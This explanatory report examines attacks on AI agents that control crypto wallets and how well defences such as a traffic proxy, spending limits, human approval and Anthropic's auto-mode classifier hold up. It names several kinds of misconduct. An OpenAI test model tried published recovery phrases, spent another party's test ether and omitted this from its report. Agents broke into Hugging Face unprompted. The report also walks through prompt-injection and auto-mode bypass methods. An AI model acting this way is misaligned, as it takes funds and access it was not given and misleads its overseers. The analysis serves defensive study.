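A guard at the wallet can't detect that a registry has sent the agent to the wrong seller. Louck's PCAT is a separate program that handles all web traffic between an agent and commerce services, including registries. It verifies signatures on what registries send, confirms that a payment address belongs to the party claiming it, blocks forged or redirected web requests, processes payments one at a time so that two can't use the same authorisation, and requires callers to identify themselves before they use sensitive tools.

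In Louck's tests, PCAT blocked the unsigned marketplace descriptions, the substituted payment address in CoralOS and the fake Fetch.ai directory, and it stopped double spending through simultaneous requests. It let through all 10,000 harmless requests and usually added well under a millisecond to each. CoralOS also puts a secret in web addresses, so the secret ends up in log files. PCAT could only warn about this, because the platform itself has to move the secret.

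According to the preprint's summary, PCAT reduces attack success to zero for four of the five classes of structural flaw. This applies only to flaws visible in the web traffic. Fourteen of the 33 flaws are elsewhere, for example in how Fetch.ai's software stores keys. One of the fourteen is AP2's failure to enforce restrictions on who may receive a payment, which is serious because those restrictions are meant to limit the damage when a seller misleads the model.

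Two of the checks also depend on third parties. Registries have to start signing their responses, and someone has to run a service that links identities to payment addresses. Without that service, PCAT records a suspicious address but still lets the payment through.

Semantic attacks are outside PCAT's scope. A signature proves that a description came from the registry, but an honest registry will sign a description even if a dishonest seller has hidden an instruction in it. PCAT would pass that description on, and the outcome would again depend on the model and the wallet.

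### The cost in autonomy

Coinbase sells its agent wallets as a way to stop waiting for human approval. An agent saves little time if a person must confirm every payment, and a standing order might do the same job if the agent can pay only small amounts to a few known sellers. Wang, Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. About a quarter of the defences they reviewed rely on a person, and they leave open whether users are willing to take part and able to write good rules. Asking for confirmation also left many of CrAIBench's tasks unfinished.

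*AESP* lets a payment through automatically if it fits an existing policy and sends the rest to the owner for review. Ghosh's results suggest how often an owner might have to step in. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, Ghosh's guard refused 13 of the 200, mostly because ordinary trading costs had used up the session budget. If the owner reviewed each refusal, that would be about one interruption every 15 transactions, which seems tolerable. But that rate depends on market prices staying close to the guard's own price data. When they drifted apart, the guard refused 45 of the 200, and an owner who gets that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

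Another reply is that spending limits make it reasonable to leave an agent unsupervised. An owner who knows they can lose at most $700 can let the agent work all week. Without a limit, the agent could empty the account, so the owner ought to watch it constantly. This argument is persuasive for an agent that pays regular suppliers or buys data for fractions of a cent, since most of its payments would fit under a tight limit.

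The objection is much stronger for an agent that looks for new things to buy. An agent that trades newly issued tokens has to send money to contracts nobody has approved, based on posts nobody has checked. Ghosh's guard would refuse any token without a price, and the agent could hardly work with an allowlist or constant confirmation. The remaining control is a separate wallet containing only as much as its owner is prepared to lose.

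## What experts say about the threat, and where they disagree

Few specialists doubt that hostile text can make an agent misuse its tools. They disagree about whether better models will solve the problem, whether the attacks should be described as AI attacking AI, and how much money is at risk. Many of them sell models, wallets or security services and tend to recommend what they sell. They may still be right, but agreement between people with different interests is better evidence than a warning from a security company.

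### Better models or better systems

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, a stranger can plant instructions in that text to find the private data and send it to him. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison is an independent programmer who accepts paid sponsorship on his blog but does not sell filters or models.

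Stealing money from a wallet agent is easier than stealing data from an agent, because the wallet agent doesn't need access to any secrets. It only has to read the thief's text and be able to pay. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, notes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) that a wallet agent could also leak data through its payments, for example in a transaction's data field or in the amounts.

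Willison doesn't expect filters to fix this. Vendors often claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. In a later blog post tagged "lethal-trifecta", he said the same of 99%, because an attacker will find the 1% that works.

Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code, claims to have done much better than 99%. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in most of its plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier judges whether the agent's actions are safe and approves or blocks them in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the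 lethal trifecta".

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the testers ran each scenario ten times, as Crosley explains in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Repeating a text is weaker evidence than trying a new one. If only the 72 scenarios are treated as independent, the upper limit is about 4%. The test also involved programming agents, not wallet agents.

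On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. He got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. The main version worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five in one configuration and four of five in another. With so few runs, these rates are very rough. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

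Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. The two results can therefore both be right, because Anthropic's newest models may be very good at ignoring planted instructions and still take unsafe actions when nothing they read looks like an instruction. For a wallet agent, the nearest equivalent is the fake bridge in Ghosh's experiment, where both models proposed the deposit and only the guard outside them refused it.

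Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, each using a different method, and attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

The companies that train models don't generally claim that training is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes defence against prompt injection and memory poisoning as continuing work for model developers. It also recommends that businesses deploying agents take measures such as isolating them, restricting their permissions and monitoring them. The model companies have an interest in sharing responsibility, but wallet developers and crypto security firms recommend much the same measures.

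LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, for example, describes a wallet toolkit whose spending rules run in code that receives only proposed transactions, never the prompts, so no message can override a limit. Sherlock's *Agentic AI Security Risks in Web3* likewise treats the danger as a problem of permissions, key custody and containing failures. Both companies have a stake in this view, since LambdaClass built the toolkit it describes and Sherlock sells security services. Their position still seems stronger, for the reasons the systems-security researchers give.

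### Full access, and the person who approves

Gary Marcus and Nathan Hamiel worry mainly about how much of the owner's computer an agent can reach. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, compared OpenClaw to "a weaponized aerosol" in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, which he published in his newsletter around the start of February 2026. Hamiel, a security researcher, told him that such agents are "operating as 'you'". UnHerd published a longer version of the quotation, in which Hamiel says that the agents work above the protections of the operating system and the browser.

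Those protections normally keep one application from reading another's data. But an agent that controls the owner's whole account can open every application, so keeping a wallet in a separate application doesn't help much.

Some enthusiasts agree. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who was at first amazed by Moltbook. After trying agents himself, he advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He had used it only in an isolated environment and was scared even then. His warning is perhaps more persuasive than Marcus's because he began as an admirer.

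Aaron Ratcliff of Merkle Science, which sells blockchain intelligence, thinks safety ultimately rests with the user, according to Brave New Coin. Willison partly agrees, since no vendor can protect someone who combines tools from several companies. But this view doesn't fit the Grok theft, because that wallet hardly had a user who could have taken responsibility for it.

Buterin wants the owner to approve large payments. In his April 2026 post, he suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day without the owner's approval and requiring both the owner and the model to approve riskier payments. He hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that few attacks will deceive both. For sums in the millions, U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Issues Pros and Cons of AI Integration in Ethereum Wallets* quotes him as preferring that the AI propose a plan, software on the owner's machine simulate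 it, and the owner confirm it by hand.

Buterin has an interest in Ethereum's success and has advised developers of such wallet tools. That interest would more likely make him enthusiastic than cautious. His post also includes a joke instruction for any language model reading it to send away all the ether it can find, which he immediately retracts.

Anthropic's research casts some doubt on the human half of his plan. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. If people and auto mode failed independently, the share getting past both would be

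0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 9.5%

compared with 11% for auto mode alone. The person would add very little.

Anthropic benefits from this result, because auto mode replaces human approval. The developers were approving commands in an experiment, and they might check payments from their own savings more carefully. Under Buterin's scheme, the owner would see fewer requests, since small payments go through automatically. If she caught half of the bad requests, 5.5% would get past both checks. His plan therefore depends heavily on the wallet rarely requesting approval.

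### Who is attacking whom

As far as anyone knows, a person started every documented theft in which an AI agent was manipulated into giving up cryptocurrency, including Freysa's prize and both losses from Grok's wallet. People presumably also built the fake documentation page that Zscaler found. The cause of the breach of 14 Bankr wallets is still unknown. Yu Xian passed on an explanation that one agent had deceived another, but it came from Bankrbot itself.

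Gal Nagli of Wiz, which sells cloud security, similarly describes Moltbook as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", as quoted by Roytburg. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Nagli says he could register a million agents in minutes. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, says in the same article that the agents' conversations were mostly performance and partly fake, but still a live demonstration of the dangers that security researchers have warned about.

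Gabrielle Tran puts more emphasis on the agents in a February 2026 commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, which does not necessarily endorse her views. In earlier influence campaigns, operators used software to reach people. On a site like Moltbook, one agent's post can steer another agent, which then advises or acts for its owner, who may never see the post.

Tran also cites early research in which groups of agents settled on shared conventions that a large enough committed minority could overturn. If agents agreed in this way on which sellers or tokens to trust, an operator with enough accounts might be able to make a fraudulent seller or token look respectable.

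Tran and Nagli disagree less than their language suggests, because in Tran's account an operator still directs the hostile agents. They differ more over what needs fixing. Nagli's colleague Ami Luttwak complains that agents on the internet have no clear identity, while Tran is more concerned with how agents decide whom to believe. The Grok theft supports Tran's concern, since Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order and carried out the order anyway.

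Some of the danger doesn't involve manipulating a model. Nolan describes 14 fake OpenClaw skills that posed as crypto trading tools and infected computers. One reached the front page of the skills marketplace and got users to paste a command that downloaded malware. Sherlock reports 824 malicious skills in early 2026. Many of these are probably ordinary malware aimed at people who happen to use agents.

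The clearest exception to the pattern of human attackers is the OpenAI research model that spent worthless test coins without permission and left this out of its report. On 26 June 2026, the model was updating a trading application and had to deploy contracts on the Sepolia test network, which requires test ether. It failed to get any from the free sources. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* describes how the model then tried publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and found one with just enough test ether.

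The model's reasoning addressed whether using the money was ethical and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model then spent them. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, 91 days later, according to *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* in Tom's Guide. By then, an owner of real ether could not have stopped the payment.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a model that took test coins using a published key. "Robbed" is a strong word for this, but nobody told the model to take the coins, and no hostile text misled it. OpenAI concluded that a model can rely on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the account holder's permission.

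Outside crypto, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tom's Guide counts this among the first cases of agents going rogue. Nobody ordered the attack, as with the test wallet, but the target wasn't another AI agent.

### How much money is at risk

In September 2025 The Economist quoted Willison as saying "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". That still seems to be true for cryptocurrency. Grok's wallet lost roughly $174,000 in May 2026, most of which was recovered. Sources disagree about the size of the March 2025 loss. Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* puts it at $330,000, while Peaster reports a loss of 4 ether, which was worth about $9,000.

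A generous total for reported losses from agents is only about $720,000, counting the larger figure for March 2025, Freysa's $47,000 prize and an estimated $170,000 from the 14 Bankr wallets. By comparison, thieves took about $280 million in 2026 from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, as Fortune reported in April, and about $292 million from Kelp, a service that pays rewards on deposited ether. Those two thefts together were nearly 800 times as large. Some losses from agents must have gone unreported, but it would take a great many small ones to match the two thefts.

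A risk can be real before it has caused known losses. OneKey's *AI Agent Security Wake-Up Call* calls planted memories a direct threat to users' funds. OneKey makes wallets, so it has a reason to warn about such threats. But experiments by Patlan and colleagues support the basic claim, though only on test networks.

The usual reply to the comparison with Drift and Kelp is that agents have lost little money because they have controlled little. Chalhoub asks what will happen when agents like Moltbook's manage financial transactions. In a May 2025 discussion of the ElizaOS research, Tyagi told Tech Brew that payment providers everywhere were moving towards letting agents make payments, and called an autonomous agent "a very risky thing".

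Willison fears that a period without serious losses will make companies careless. In February 2026 he called Moltbook his pick for the most likely cause of a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after people ignored safety warnings. He also predicted such a disaster for programming agents in 2026, and wrote in August that he very much hoped he was wrong.

Companies have kept launching products for agents. Three days after the Grok theft, Amazon's cloud business introduced a payment service with Coinbase and Stripe that lets agents pay without waiting for human approval. Five weeks later, Consensys released an early version of a MetaMask wallet for agents that works on ten blockchains. Irish Tech News complains that neither company delayed or reconsidered its launch. But three days is too short to redesign a product, and a launch can be reasonable if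 the wallet has good limits.

There seems to be no sound count of how much money agents control, which makes it hard to judge how fast the exposure is growing. One estimate for bots built on ElizaOS is over $25 million, but it comes with no explanation of who counted the money or how. Brave New Coin cites an April 2025 survey in which 87% of crypto users said they would let AI agents manage at least a tenth of their portfolio. That measures willingness, and people often don't do what they say they would in surveys. Blockchain records can't provide a count either, because a signature looks the same whether a person or an agent decided to pay.

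Payments through x402 are easier to count. You et al. sampled payments from the public ledger of Base and found a median of about half a cent. Their sample is probably better evidence than any of these estimates, but it can't give the total, and ordinary scripts, not only AI agents, can use x402.

According to Asianet Newsable's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready*, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase expects agents to soon make more transactions than people, and Changpeng Zhao, founder of the exchange Binance, expects them to eventually make far more payments. Both men have built businesses on crypto transactions. Their predictions could come true without putting much money at risk, since a billion payments of half a cent total only $5 million.

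The reply about growing exposure depends a lot on how quickly the balances grow. Suppose thieves steal 1% of the money that agents control each year. Agents would have to control $28 billion for the annual loss to match Drift's. The total would take about ten years to reach that level from $25 million if it doubled every year, and about three if it grew tenfold each year. The 1% is invented, and the real share would probably rise along with the balances, because an attacker who ignores a wallet with $200 in it may spend weeks on one that holds $2 million.

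Agents might also prevent some thefts. At a conference in Singapore, Buterin described using an agent on his own computer to update his entry in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to blockchain addresses. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin imagina agentes de IA que operan en Ethereum por vos* (2026) reports that the update took five minutes and didn't involve a website. Buterin contrasted this with the attack on the wallet Safe, which exploited a weakness in the web page where people signed transactions. An agent that builds the transaction on the owner's machine avoids such pages.

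He warned at the same event that malicious instructions could still mislead the agent. On another occasion, Asianet Newsable reports, he said that someone's entry in the same name service could contain text that makes a visiting agent send them all its owner's coins. An owner who uses an agent instead of websites therefore trades the risk of a hacked page for the risk of a malicious entry. People haven't used wallet agents long enough to know which risk will cost them more.
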